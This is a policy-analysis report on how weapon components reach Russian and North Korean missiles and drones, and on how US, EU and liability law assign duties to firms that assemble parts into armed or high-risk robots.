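In January 2025 CAR asked a European manufacturer about a signal relay from a North Korean missile. The company said it could not track its products because it designs the relay for many civilian uses, mass-produces it without serial numbers, and sells it through several distributors. It also said it cannot see or control later sales, some of which happen online.

CAR traced two parts from other North Korean missiles further. Their manufacturer, also in the EU, had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One had been attending China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited it. Another appeared as a customer for parts from missiles that CAR documented in both March and September 2024. The wholesalers are the last known holders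 of the parts before a North Korean factory. The early sales all looked like ordinary trade, so an official inspecting the first shipment would have found nothing wrong.

CAR concludes from cases like this that diversion typically happens after the manufacturer's sale, often at the distributor level. Its traces covered hundreds of supply chains and many manufacturers, but they led to just a handful of large distributors. This is the best evidence so far for any alternative to the integrator as a control point, because a handful of companies is few enough to watch. It is weaker evidence that those distributors are careless, since a company that handles a large share of the world's electronics will handle many diverted parts even if it is as careful as everyone else. But an overseer looking for a control point mainly needs a company that many parts pass through, whether or not that company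 is careless.

Distributors are weaker at identifying what a part is for. CAR says they face many of the same difficulties as manufacturers in doing this. Hayes adds that the original manufacturer often has information that would expose a suspicious purchase, and that distributors usually don't have it. CAR's method works partly because it combines records from many companies, but it does so only after the weapon has landed. If manufacturers and large distributors compared records before shipping, they might catch some of the same buyers earlier.

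Information about export restrictions sometimes gets lost by accident. Britain has an export control on aircraft and drone parts that applies only to Iran. Hayes says many British companies that never trade with Iran treat these parts as uncontrolled, because keeping the records costs money and brings them no benefit. A customer who then resells the parts to Iran can plausibly say that nobody mentioned a restriction.

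The biggest weakness of distributors as a control point is that a determined buyer can replace them. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. *How Western Tech Entered Russia's Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025) describes the same pattern at SMT-Aylogik, a Russian company that imported parts for Orlan military drones. After the invasion, SMT-Aylogik lost all but one of its direct German suppliers and found others in China, Turkey and India. The United States sanctioned the Turkish supplier in September 2023, but its recorded shipments continued until December. After the United States sanctioned SMT-Aylogik, the company's trade shrank but did not stop.

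Many of these replacements are outside the coalition's jurisdiction. Setting up a company in Hong Kong requires neither a physical office nor a resident owner, so a sanctioned trader could fairly easily start again under another name. The few large distributors seem a better target than the small traders further along the supply chain, because they are harder to replace and have more to lose.

### The parts on the priority list

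The coalition's main aid for exporters is the Common High Priority List, which the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States drew up. It names goods that Russia's weapons industry especially wants. The February 2024 version has 50 customs categories in four tiers. The top tier covers integrated circuits that Russia cannot make and few others produce. The list shows exporters and officials which goods to check most closely. It does not itself ban them, since other controls and sanctions already cover them.

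CAR checked parts from Shaheds, a Russian cruise missile and a North Korean ballistic missile against the list, which covered more than 90% of them. By comparison, very few of the Shahed parts met the threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an older informal agreement among states to restrict missile exports.

Hayes is less impressed and calls the list's coverage "poorly targeted". Both judgements can be right, because the list covers nearly all the parts that end up in weapons but also covers a vast number of innocent sales of the same parts. Companies that sell small quantities of cheap parts to many buyers have little incentive to check each customer. The list is meant to give them one by making prosecution more likely, and Hayes reports that British authorities already ask exporters to prove that they made proper checks.

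He would add a broader end-use control, starting with drone parts. An exporter would need a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knew of a prohibited use, if the government had told it of one, or if it had reason to suspect one. The "reason to suspect" test is important because a rule that depends on actual knowledge rewards companies for not asking how their products will be used.

Hayes concedes that his proposal would not reach parts made outside the participating countries. Elsewhere in the study, he notes that many drones have nothing military about them until someone arms them, usually just before use or at the point of use, so a motor supplier may have no reason to suspect anything.

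### Denial or substitution in one missile

Controls could still help by making new foreign parts harder to get. CAR looked for this effect in a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv in August 2024. Many electronic parts carry a code for their date of manufacture, and CAR analysed 466 parts from the missile by year and origin. Russian companies made 29% of the parts marked 2021, 90% of those marked 2023 and 94% of those marked 2024.

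The rise suggests that sanctions had cut off foreign supply (denial) and Russian factories had filled the gap (substitution), but part of it could have appeared without sanctions. Russia built the missile between April and June 2024. A Russian part marked 2024 only had to travel from one Russian factory to another, whereas a foreign one might have had to pass through several traders. Suppose a factory always uses equal numbers of Russian and foreign parts, and that Russian parts arrive two months after manufacture and foreign ones after a year. In a missile built in May 2024, every part marked 2024 would be Russian, even though half of all the parts were foreign.

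The 2023 figure is better evidence, because foreign parts from early that year had more than twelve months to arrive. Foreign parts could also arrive within months, since a Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a Chinese part from January of that year. CAR's percentages imply that the Kh-69 had about 210 Russian parts from 2023 but only about 23 foreign parts from that year. Just over half of the 466 parts were foreign, so most of the foreign parts must have been older. Either the missile's builders were using up a stockpile or traders were selling them old stock.

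The most likely explanation is that the controls denied Russia some foreign parts, which encouraged it to substitute Russian ones for a good many. Separating the effects of denial and substitution would require knowing whether the Russian parts cost more or worked less well, and whether Russia built fewer missiles as a result, which the dates don't show. Substitution had also gone much further for some parts than for others. Russian companies made 30 of the 39 transistors of one common type in the missile's computer and thermal camera, but only 20 of its 71 voltage converters.

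All this evidence concerns one missile model, and newer evidence on another is less encouraging for the coalition. On 14 May 2026 Russia attacked Ukraine with Kh-101 cruise missiles built only weeks earlier. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that new missiles still contained a significant share of Western parts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026).

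### American parts in 2026

Drones offer a clearer test, because Russia uses so many that its stocks of parts should run down quickly. Vlasiuk said in Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* that Shaheds Russia launched in late March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025. He said most of the parts in these drones were genuine, though some were counterfeit.

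In August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a newer jet-powered model. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that it contained nearly 100 foreign parts, 12 of them with readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. A microcontroller branded STMicroelectronics, a European company, was about six months old. Twelve parts from one drone are a small sample, and the details come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in tighter sanctions. But even one part from 2026 shows that a supply route was open that year.

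STMicroelectronics and Vishay, an American company, told Yurchenko about their compliance programmes but did not explain how their parts had reached Russia. But Vlasiuk told RBC-Ukraine that Dutch parts in Shaheds had become noticeably rarer after Ukraine and regulators worked with the Dutch manufacturer NXP. He also said that US agencies had shut down more than a dozen supply schemes in a year. So manufacturers and police can close particular routes, though it is hard to find evidence that this left Russia with fewer drones.

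One reason is that Chinese parts have replaced some Western ones. *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that Chinese parts made up 60–65% of the electronics in a Geran-2 that Ukraine examined in May 2025, putting American parts second for the first time. However, the American share can fall without the number of American parts falling. Vlasiuk's comparison, quoted in Ukrinform's *Presidential Envoy*, lists 38 American parts in both a 2023 Shahed and a 2025 one. The share fell because the total number of foreign parts rose from more than 60 to more than 100. Vlasiuk still saw progress, because the later American parts came from lesser-known manufacturers and he thought fewer of the parts were of high quality.

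The newest models have moved back towards American parts. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, counts 76 American parts among the 98 foreign ones in a Geran-4, and 81 among 115 in a Geran-5. The Ukrainian air force said in Rozouvan's *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (2026) that these jet-powered drones made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks by August 2026, although propeller-driven Shaheds remained more common overall. Russia's suppliers may replace Western parts once a design has settled, then start with Western parts again in the next design, but two drones are too few to be sure.

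Shumlianskyi also reports that Chinese manufacturers build the flight computers for both jets specifically for Alabuga, using some Western parts. An American chip company or its distributor would see an ordinary order from a Chinese electronics firm, and the chip would enter Russia inside a larger unit. The firm that builds the computer knows much more, because it is filling a drone factory's order. That firm is a small integrator in the middle of the supply chain, and a foreign regulator might learn more by finding it than by tracing many more chips.

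### Parts with few sources

The coalition's difficulties come largely from trying to restrict parts that many companies sell. Drone makers outside China face the reverse problem, because supply is concentrated in one country. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI based on interviews with 18 specialists, reports that China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts. China also produces around 90% of the world's neodymium, a metal used in the strong magnets that drone motors need.

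A dedicated hobbyist can build a motor by hand. The bottlenecks are the magnet inside it and the skill to make thousands of identical motors cheaply. One of Tollast's interviewees thought a buyer could insist on magnets from outside China, but at ten times the cost. Non-Chinese video transmission chips can cost Taiwanese companies up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. The premium for other parts is smaller. In 2025, flight and speed controllers that met US rules against Chinese parts cost about $180 a pair, against $70 for a comparable Chinese set.

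Batteries caused the most visible trouble. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after it sold drones to Taiwan. On 30 October (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that its only customer there was the National Fire Agency. The Chinese authorities ordered the company's only battery supplier, a Dongguan factory owned by the Japanese company TDK, to stop supplying Skydio, according to Chang and Wu in *US drone maker Skydio faces battery crisis amid China sanctions*.

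Skydio had already moved most of its supply chain out of China, and batteries were among the few parts left. Bry's *China's Sanctions on Skydio* announced that the company would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new sources until the following spring. One battery per drone is a serious restriction for a fire brigade that wants to keep a drone in the air. But Skydio had stock and continued to deliver drones. It was also already developing other suppliers, so the cut-off's quick effect was never likely to last.

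China knew it wanted to hurt Skydio, so it could order the company's only battery supplier to refuse that one customer instead of restricting batteries in general. Refusing to supply a named company works much better when the buyer obeys the law. Skydio is well known and has government customers, so it could hardly have bought the batteries through a chain of shell companies, as Russian importers do.

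A government that can cut off the supply of parts may not want to use that power against the buyers that others worry about. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* quotes an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Russia could not keep up the pace of its Shahed production without Chinese parts. China is therefore probably the government best placed to slow that production. Yet Tollast reports that China exported drones worth $14.5 million directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times what it sold directly to Ukraine.

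China's newest rules could change this. Since 18 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for autopilots and engines specially designed for drones, and for some complete drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that the rules cover parts Russia uses in Shaheds and that Ukraine welcomed them. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) explains that they also make it easier to export some products widely used by civilians. The rules have been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to tell how many licences officials will refuse, or to whom.

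Export controls on magnets are a doubtful way to prevent weaponization, because a government can give them up in pursuit of other interests. In October 2025 China announced its strictest controls yet on rare earths and magnets, which applied even to products with trace Chinese content, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025). By November 2026 China was extending a pause on its rare earth curbs by two months as part of a trade truce with Washington, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

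### When control of a part bites

The more routes a part can take to a buyer, the harder it is to close them all. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of closing each route, and the routes are independent. The chance of closing all of them is then 81% for two routes and only 12% for twenty. The real chance is lower when the buyer can open new routes, as SMT-Aylogik did, and higher when one investigation exposes several routes at once, which is a good reason to start with the large distributors.

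A drone needs all its essential parts, so the authorities can ignore a hundred ordinary chips if they can deny the builder one part it can't do without. US action against sales of AI modules may be an example. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 15, 2026* reports that, according to Vlasiuk, this action has probably kept Russia from using AI widely in its Shaheds. The drones still fly without the modules, so the control has limited what they can do but not how many there are. Its effect may not last, because a cheap Chinese computer board has already appeared on some Russian drones that fly themselves, as Tollast notes.

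A control that raises the price of a part does not necessarily stop buyers from getting it. If a part makes up a share *s* of a drone's cost and its price rises *m*-fold, the drone's cost is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). A tenfold rise in the part's price would bring the cost of a $500 drone to $725 if the part made up 5% of the original cost, and to $1,850 if it made up 30% (both shares are invented). An army at war would probably pay the extra $225, but a company selling survey drones to farmers might lose its market. A control on parts can therefore easily do more damage to civilian integrators than to military ones.

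Cutting off a part stops production only if the builder's stock runs out before a substitute arrives. Skydio rationed its stock to make it last, and the older foreign parts in the Kh-69 suggest that Russian missile makers or their suppliers had stock to draw on.

Controlling a part therefore works when the overseer can cut off nearly every source, and the builder can neither redesign its product to avoid the part nor find a replacement at a price it will pay before stocks run out. The overseer must also be willing to refuse the sale and able to identify the buyer behind any intermediaries. Skydio's battery met all these conditions for a few months, but the ordinary chips in a Shahed drone meet hardly any of them.

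Controls on parts also hinder large integrators more than small ones. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. A control that blocked 99% of the motors for a million such drones would leave an army with enough for 10,000, which could be a military disaster. But a person who wants to arm one drone needs only one set of motors, and can take them from a drone they already own.

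## Whom the law treats as the maker

Where controls on parts fail, the law can still treat whoever assembles the parts as the maker of a new machine and place duties on them. Laws differ in whom they cover, so a firm can count as the maker under one and as an ordinary customer under another. US arms rules bind manufacturers and exporters, the EU's AI Act binds "providers", and liability law distinguishes the maker of a product from the maker of a component.

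An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A company sells a four-legged robot for inspecting factories, with software that reads gauges. A second firm, the integrator, buys the robot, adds a payload and installs an AI model from a third company, the model developer. The example has two versions, and the robot maker does the same thing in both. In the civilian version, the payload is a better camera, and the robot identifies passers-by from their faces. In the armed version, the payload is a remotely operated gun.

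### Arming the robot under US law

The US State Department controls exports of everything on the US Munitions List, whose entries are called "defense articles". The list, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), includes ground vehicles that are armed or specially designed as firing platforms. Under a note to the list, these vehicles may be remote-controlled or autonomous, and wheeled, tracked or "multi-pedal", so a walking robot with a gun on it is a defense article. The aircraft entries include armed drones.

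The inspection robot would not normally be on the list, even if an army bought it to patrol its bases. Under the US Department of State's *22 CFR Part 120*, whether a customer intends to use an article for a military or civilian purpose does not by itself decide its classification. The classification changes once the integrator fits the gun, even if every other part came from a shop, so assembly can turn uncontrolled parts into a controlled system.

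The rules for parts depend on the term "specially designed", which the eCFR's *Specially designed* defines in two steps. The first step covers any part for use in or with a defense article, which would include the armed robot's leg motors. The second step exempts many of those parts, including screws, springs and wire. It also exempts a part if an unlisted product that has gone into production contains one with the same function and performance and an equivalent form. The leg motors qualify for this exemption because the unarmed robot uses the same ones. Two further exemptions cover parts whose developers knew they would suit both listed and unlisted products, and general-purpose parts whose developers had no particular product in mind.

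Under the older, stricter standard, even a minimal modification for a military product turned a part into a defense article, according to the National Law Review. The newer definition frees makers of general-purpose parts from most of these duties. To use either of the last two exemptions, however, a company must have documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, that show what its developers knew. A robot maker that designs a special bracket at an army's request and never records a civilian use for it could struggle to claim either exemption.

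The list names some parts, including gun mounts and the computers that connect a vehicle to its weapon. A listed part remains controlled after an integrator builds it into something unlisted. If the integrator fitted the civilian robot with a listed military sensor for detecting targets, the whole robot would become a listed vehicle, however small the sensor's share of the price.

The most useful US rule for monitoring integrators requires anyone in the business of manufacturing defense articles in the United States to register with the State Department, even if they never export anything. The department counts a single occasion of manufacturing as enough. The integrator of the armed robot therefore has to register, but the maker of the unarmed one does not. Registration produces something like the list of integrators that the invented screening example assumed. But a person who arms one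 robot for his own use could argue that he is not in any business.

An American integrator also needs the State Department's approval before it helps a foreign firm assemble a defense article. Such help is a "defense service" even if the integrator supplies no parts.

### American parts in a foreign robot

Most of the robot's parts are not on the munitions list, but the US Commerce Department controls many of them under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules can apply abroad, so an integrator in another country may need a US licence to send its robot to a third country.

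Whether American export regulations cover a foreign-made product depends partly on the *de minimis* rule. The regulations generally apply if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the product's value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations. Parts count only if they would need a licence for the product's destination.

Suppose a foreign robot is worth $20,000 and contains $4,000 of controlled American chips. The American share is 20%, so the integrator can send the robot to most countries without an American licence, but not to an embargoed one. If the integrator adds $25,000 of its own equipment and software, the robot is worth $45,000 and the American share falls to about 9%, below both limits, although the chips are the same. The more an integrator adds, the less likely the product is to need an American licence. There are exceptions. American controls apply to some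 parts, including any on the munitions list, however small their share, and separate rules cover certain foreign goods made with American technology.

End-use rules fill some of the gaps. An exporter may need a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled part if it knows the part is for a forbidden use, such as building long-range drones in certain countries. Other rules cover military uses in countries including China and Russia. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly likely, so an exporter can't safely ignore obvious signs.

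These rules bind whoever exports the goods, which could be the motor maker, a distributor or the integrator. The integrator often knows the most about the end use. But if it buys its parts and sells the robot in its own country, it has exported nothing, so the end-use rules mostly don't apply.

### The catch-all in European law

The closest equivalent in Europe is Article 4 of the dual-use regulation that the European Union (2021) adopted. The regulation has a list of controlled goods, Annex I. Article 4 is a "catch-all" that can apply to anything dual-use that is not on the list. The exporter's duty depends on how much it knows:

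- If the authorities have told the exporter that the goods are or may be for a forbidden use, it needs a licence.
- If the exporter itself is aware of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.
- If the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, it needs a licence only where a member state has chosen to require one.

Hayes's proposal for Britain would make the test of suspicion much more prominent than it is here.

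The catch-all in Article 4 covers only three kinds of use: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles that can deliver them; military uses in a country under an arms embargo; and parts for military goods that left a member state illegally. Military use includes "incorporation into" goods on a member state's military list. If a European motor maker learns that a customer in an embargoed country will build its motors into armed robots, it has to notify the authorities. If the customer is in a country without an embargo, the military-use rule does not apply, even if the customer openly says that it makes armed robots.

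The exporter is normally whoever holds the contract with the foreign customer and has the power to send the goods out of the EU. A motor maker that sells to an integrator in the same country is therefore not an exporter. If the integrator sells the finished robot outside the EU, it has the exporter's duty because it exports the robot, not because it assembled it. Making software available electronically to someone outside the EU also counts as exporting, so an integrator that sells its robot only at home may still be an exporter if it sends the control software outside the EU.

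The regulation's definition of "technical assistance" includes help with manufacture, assembly and testing. A firm that gives a foreign customer such help needs a licence if the authorities have told it about a forbidden use, and must notify them if it is aware of one. But this EU-wide rule covers only help with goods on the Annex I list. It would not cover a European engineer who shows a foreign workshop how to combine unlisted motors and controllers, although national law or sanctions might.

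Assembly can also create a listed product from unlisted parts. Annex I lists drones that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. Endurance depends on the weight, motors and battery together, so an integrator may reach an hour using only unlisted parts.

The armed robot would normally fall under national military lists instead, which include ground vehicles modified for military use. Under Britain's list, such a modification is a structural, electrical or mechanical change involving at least one component specially designed for military use. An integrator who uses only civilian parts to prepare a robot for soldiers may therefore not have "modified" it in this sense, though fitting a gun would much more clearly count.

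*Below the Threshold* (2026), by Balavoine, Lonergan and colleagues, undergraduates in a research group at Tufts University, criticises Britain's version of these controls because the control list sets performance limits that many parts of FPV drones do not reach. For everything below the limits, officials rely on exporters to decide whether they need a licence, and review a shipment in advance only if the exporter applies for a licence or asks for guidance. This account of the incentives is persuasive. But Balavoine and colleagues also infer that many firms evade the rules deliberately, and they have little direct evidence for this, since a wrongly classified shipment can also be an honest mistake.

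They would respond with more oversight of parts, although the limits were meant to spare ordinary electronics. A European Commission proposal on defence goods takes the opposite approach. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Strengthening EU Readiness*, the Commission has called on member states not to restrict transfers of components within the EU when a firm will build them into a final product. That would leave more of the checking to whoever exports the finished system.

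The dual-use regulation may change. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation. The Commission also reported that member states refused 487 transactions in 2024 because of end-use risks, while authorising exports worth €77.6 billion. The public consultation closes on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Article 4 still applies to exporters until the EU amends it.

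### A limit of 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose limits very few Shahed parts met, sets its main thresholds for complete systems. Its members are supposed to be most reluctant to export rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They also control drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load. The regime does not bind companies, but each government applies it through its own export licences, so the duty falls on the exporter.

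An engine has no range until someone combines it with an airframe and fuel, so an integrator can push a drone over the range limit by choosing a larger fuel tank or a lighter body. The US rules in the eCFR define an aircraft's range as the distance it can fly one way, at its most efficient speed and height, with no wind and no fuel in reserve. By this measure, a survey drone that can fly 160 kilometres and return has a range of about 320 kilometres.

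These thresholds suit missiles but fit small robots and drones poorly. The US version could cover the four-legged robot only as a launcher for a large missile or drone, and an FPV drone's range is well short of 300 kilometres. The regime also controls some engines and guidance equipment separately, but ordinary hobby parts are far below those limits too.

### When an integrator becomes an AI provider

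The EU's AI Act places most of its safety duties for "high-risk" AI systems on the provider. A firm that develops such a system and sells it under its own name is a provider from the start. Article 25 covers firms that begin with somebody else's system. European Commission's *Article 25*, the amended text, lists three ways such a firm can become the provider:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
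2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

In the civilian version of the robot, the integrator takes the robot maker's gauge-reading software and adapts it to identify passers-by. Identifying people remotely from their faces is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act, so the third route applies. The integrator replaces the robot maker as the provider of that particular system. No other law in this comparison transfers the maker's role so explicitly.

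The robot maker must still give the integrator enough technical documents to check compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The integrator and the suppliers of its other parts, including the model developer, must agree in writing on what information and assistance the integrator needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if anyone can download the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking these duties to cooperate.

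Under Article 25, a robot maker has no duty to help an integrator if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A ban in a contract does little to stop a later integrator, as Boston Dynamics' conditions of sale showed, but it would still protect the maker. An integrator who ignored it would have all the provider's duties and less of the information needed to fulfil them.

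The integrator probably does not become the provider of the AI *model*, which has its own duties under the act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the act does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a general-purpose model. It describes the test in the Commission's guidelines, under which a firm generally becomes the provider of a modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An integrator who retrains a model slightly for a robot might use a thousandth of the original amount. One who only writes instructions and connects tools does no training, even if those tools greatly change what the system can do.

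Article 25 also has a large exception for robots. Some AI is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine, such as software that stops a robot before it hits someone. The European Union has moved such AI out of most of the AI Act and into its Machinery Regulation, where the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by 2 August 2028. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, anyone who makes a substantial change that affects a machine's safety takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless they are a non-professional changing their own machine for their own use.

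As of December 2026, Article 25 of the AI Act does not yet bind anyone. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as identifying people, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An integrator that lawfully sells one unit of a robot before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

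The meaning of a "substantial" modification is also uncertain. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on that question and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre. An integrator whose robot gets monthly software updates will need to know which updates count as substantial modifications.

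### The military exclusion

None of this applies to the armed robot if the integrator builds it only for an army. The AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion on member states' responsibility for national security and the application of public international law to defence.

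The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* paraphrases the exclusion as covering systems "exclusively designed for" such purposes. The exclusion in the act is broader, because it also covers use "with or without modification". If an army uses an ordinary inspection robot only for military patrols, the act does not cover that use, even though nobody designed the robot for soldiers. The act still covers the robot maker's civilian sales.

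The result is odd if one thinks of the AI Act as a way to prevent weaponization. From December 2027, an integrator who adds face recognition to a civilian robot will have many duties under the act, while one who adds a gun for an army will have none. Lawmakers had an understandable reason, since weapons have their own rules, but those rules are mostly national and may not require anyone to explain how the AI model works.

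The military exclusion would not cover a private security company that arms a robot. But Annex III does not list weapons as a separate category of high-risk use, so the company would have the high-risk duties only if the robot also did something on the list, such as identifying people.

### Who pays when the robot hurts someone

Liability law applies after an injury, when a court must decide who pays. In the United States, it is mainly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes harm. The seller of a sound component is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made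 the product defective and caused the harm.

Suppose the integrator's camera is too heavy, and the robot topples onto a visitor. If the robot maker supplied its standard model and had no part in the design, the integrator is liable and the robot maker ordinarily isn't. Both may be liable if the robot maker's engineers helped design the camera mounting, but general technical advice alone doesn't count as substantial participation.

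This is a fair way to divide the cost of accidents, but it gives component makers a reason to stay out of their customers' projects. A maker that wants to prevent weaponization needs to learn what its customers are building. Asking a few questions before a sale shouldn't create liability, but a cautious lawyer might well prefer that the company not get involved at all.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats integrators similarly. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, including when it is a component of something else.

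If a defective component makes the whole robot defective, an injured person can claim against both the integrator and the component's maker. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. They are not liable for harm from a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

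Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A company that builds the software into a product it sells can still be liable for the software's defects. For example, if a volunteer project gave away a faulty autopilot program and a company put it in a drone that crashed, the victim would claim against the company, which could not argue that the volunteers were the manufacturer. Commercial integrators therefore have a strong reason to test free software. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away an AI model partly to attract customers.

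Neither system does much about deliberate attacks. The injured person normally has to show a defect, and an armed robot that hits its target may have worked as the integrator intended. Under other rules, the victim could sue the attacker, or perhaps a supplier who carelessly equipped him. Liability for defects therefore gives integrators good reason to build safer machines but little reason to refuse dangerous customers.

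### Domestic assembly and private individuals

The table applies these laws to the robot maker, the integrator and a private person who arms a robot at home and keeps it.

| Law | Robot maker | Commercial integrator | Private person at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arms rules | Usually no duty for an unarmed general-purpose robot | Must register if it arms even one robot, and get approval to export it | Registration doubtful if not in business |
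| US and EU end-use rules | Duties if it exports knowing of a forbidden use | The same duties if it exports | No duty without an export |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Must help a new provider, unless it ruled out high-risk uses | Provider's duties for high-risk uses, but none for exclusively military ones | A weapon alone is not a high-risk use |
| EU product liability | Liable for a defective robot | Liable for the finished product | Outside the directive without commercial activity |

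Of the rules in the table, only US registration requires an integrator to identify itself because it makes weapons, even if it never exports them. The EU's dual-use regulation has no equivalent, since a sale within one member state is not an export. National laws fill part of the gap. Germany, for example, requires a licence to manufacture weapons of war. But these laws vary by country, and some cover the gun more clearly than the robot that carries it.

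Private individuals are harder to regulate in advance. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone who uses AI in a "personal non-professional activity". This exclusion is sensible for casual chatbot users, and it makes little difference for someone planning an attack, who is unlikely to comply with a deployer's duties anyway. Criminal and firearms law still applies to that person. US federal law also forbids anyone to fly an armed drone without authorisation, but that duty falls on the operator and applies only when the drone flies.

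The police can arrest such a person if they find the weapon or evidence of a plot, but these laws give no one a duty to notice him beforehand. He files no export declaration for an official to read, and the domestic shop that sold him the parts usually had no duty to ask what they were for.

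## Defence contractors that assemble systems for the military

Unlike a person arming a robot at home, a defence contractor has usually registered with the government, and its customer has put in writing what the machine is for. This should make defence contractors the easiest integrators to oversee, though American experience in the 2000s suggests that it depends heavily on how much the customer understands.

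### From requirements to acceptance

Suppose an army wants a robot that patrols a fence all night, carries a gun and stops if it loses its radio link. The prime contractor turns these requirements into specifications, such as hours of battery life, and decides which parts to make and which to buy from subcontractors.

The contractor then defines the interfaces, which are the points where parts meet. The gun mount has to fit the robot's back, and the operator's console has to use the same message format as the robot. If two suppliers understand an interface differently, their parts can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined.

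Developmental tests check the robot against its specifications, and operational tests check whether soldiers can use it in realistic conditions. Once the government formally accepts the robot, it usually has a harder time making the contractor fix a fault.

Assembling a military system produces specifications, subcontracts, interface documents and test reports. An overseer could use these records to learn what the army asked for, who supplied each part, and whether the robot stopped when testers cut its radio link.

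The army has no contract with the company that sold the radio to the prime contractor. It reaches that company through flow-down clauses, which are terms that the prime contractor must copy into its subcontracts and that subcontractors often must copy into their own. For example, under a standard US Defense Department clause on electronic parts, a contractor that is neither the maker nor an authorised supplier of a part must have a process for tracking it from the original maker to the government's acceptance of the product. Conflict Armament Research has to piece together this kind of history from wreckage, whereas a US official can ask for it before the government pays.

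These records have limits. Contractors need not include the electronic-parts clause in subcontracts with the original manufacturer, and many other clauses exempt ordinary commercial products, so a motor maker may have few extra duties. The records also show which parts went into a weapon, but not where else those parts went. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the main federal purchasing rules. Officials must then negotiate many of the terms that a normal contract would include automatically. The largest American experiment in handing integration to a contractor began with one of these agreements.

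### Boeing and Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan to replace most of its combat vehicles with crewed and uncrewed machines linked by a single network. In May 2003 the Army hired Boeing as "lead systems integrator", with SAIC assisting. A lead systems integrator does a prime contractor's job and also helps the buyer manage the programme. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the arrangement.

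Boeing's powers covered nearly every step of integration. It refined the requirements with the Army and awarded the main subcontracts, although the Army could veto its choices. It led developmental testing and jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes. Boeing was also a supplier, as one of its units wrote the software that every machine in the programme would depend on. As integrator, it awarded another of its own units the contract for the soldiers' display software. A later version of the contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further subcontracts.

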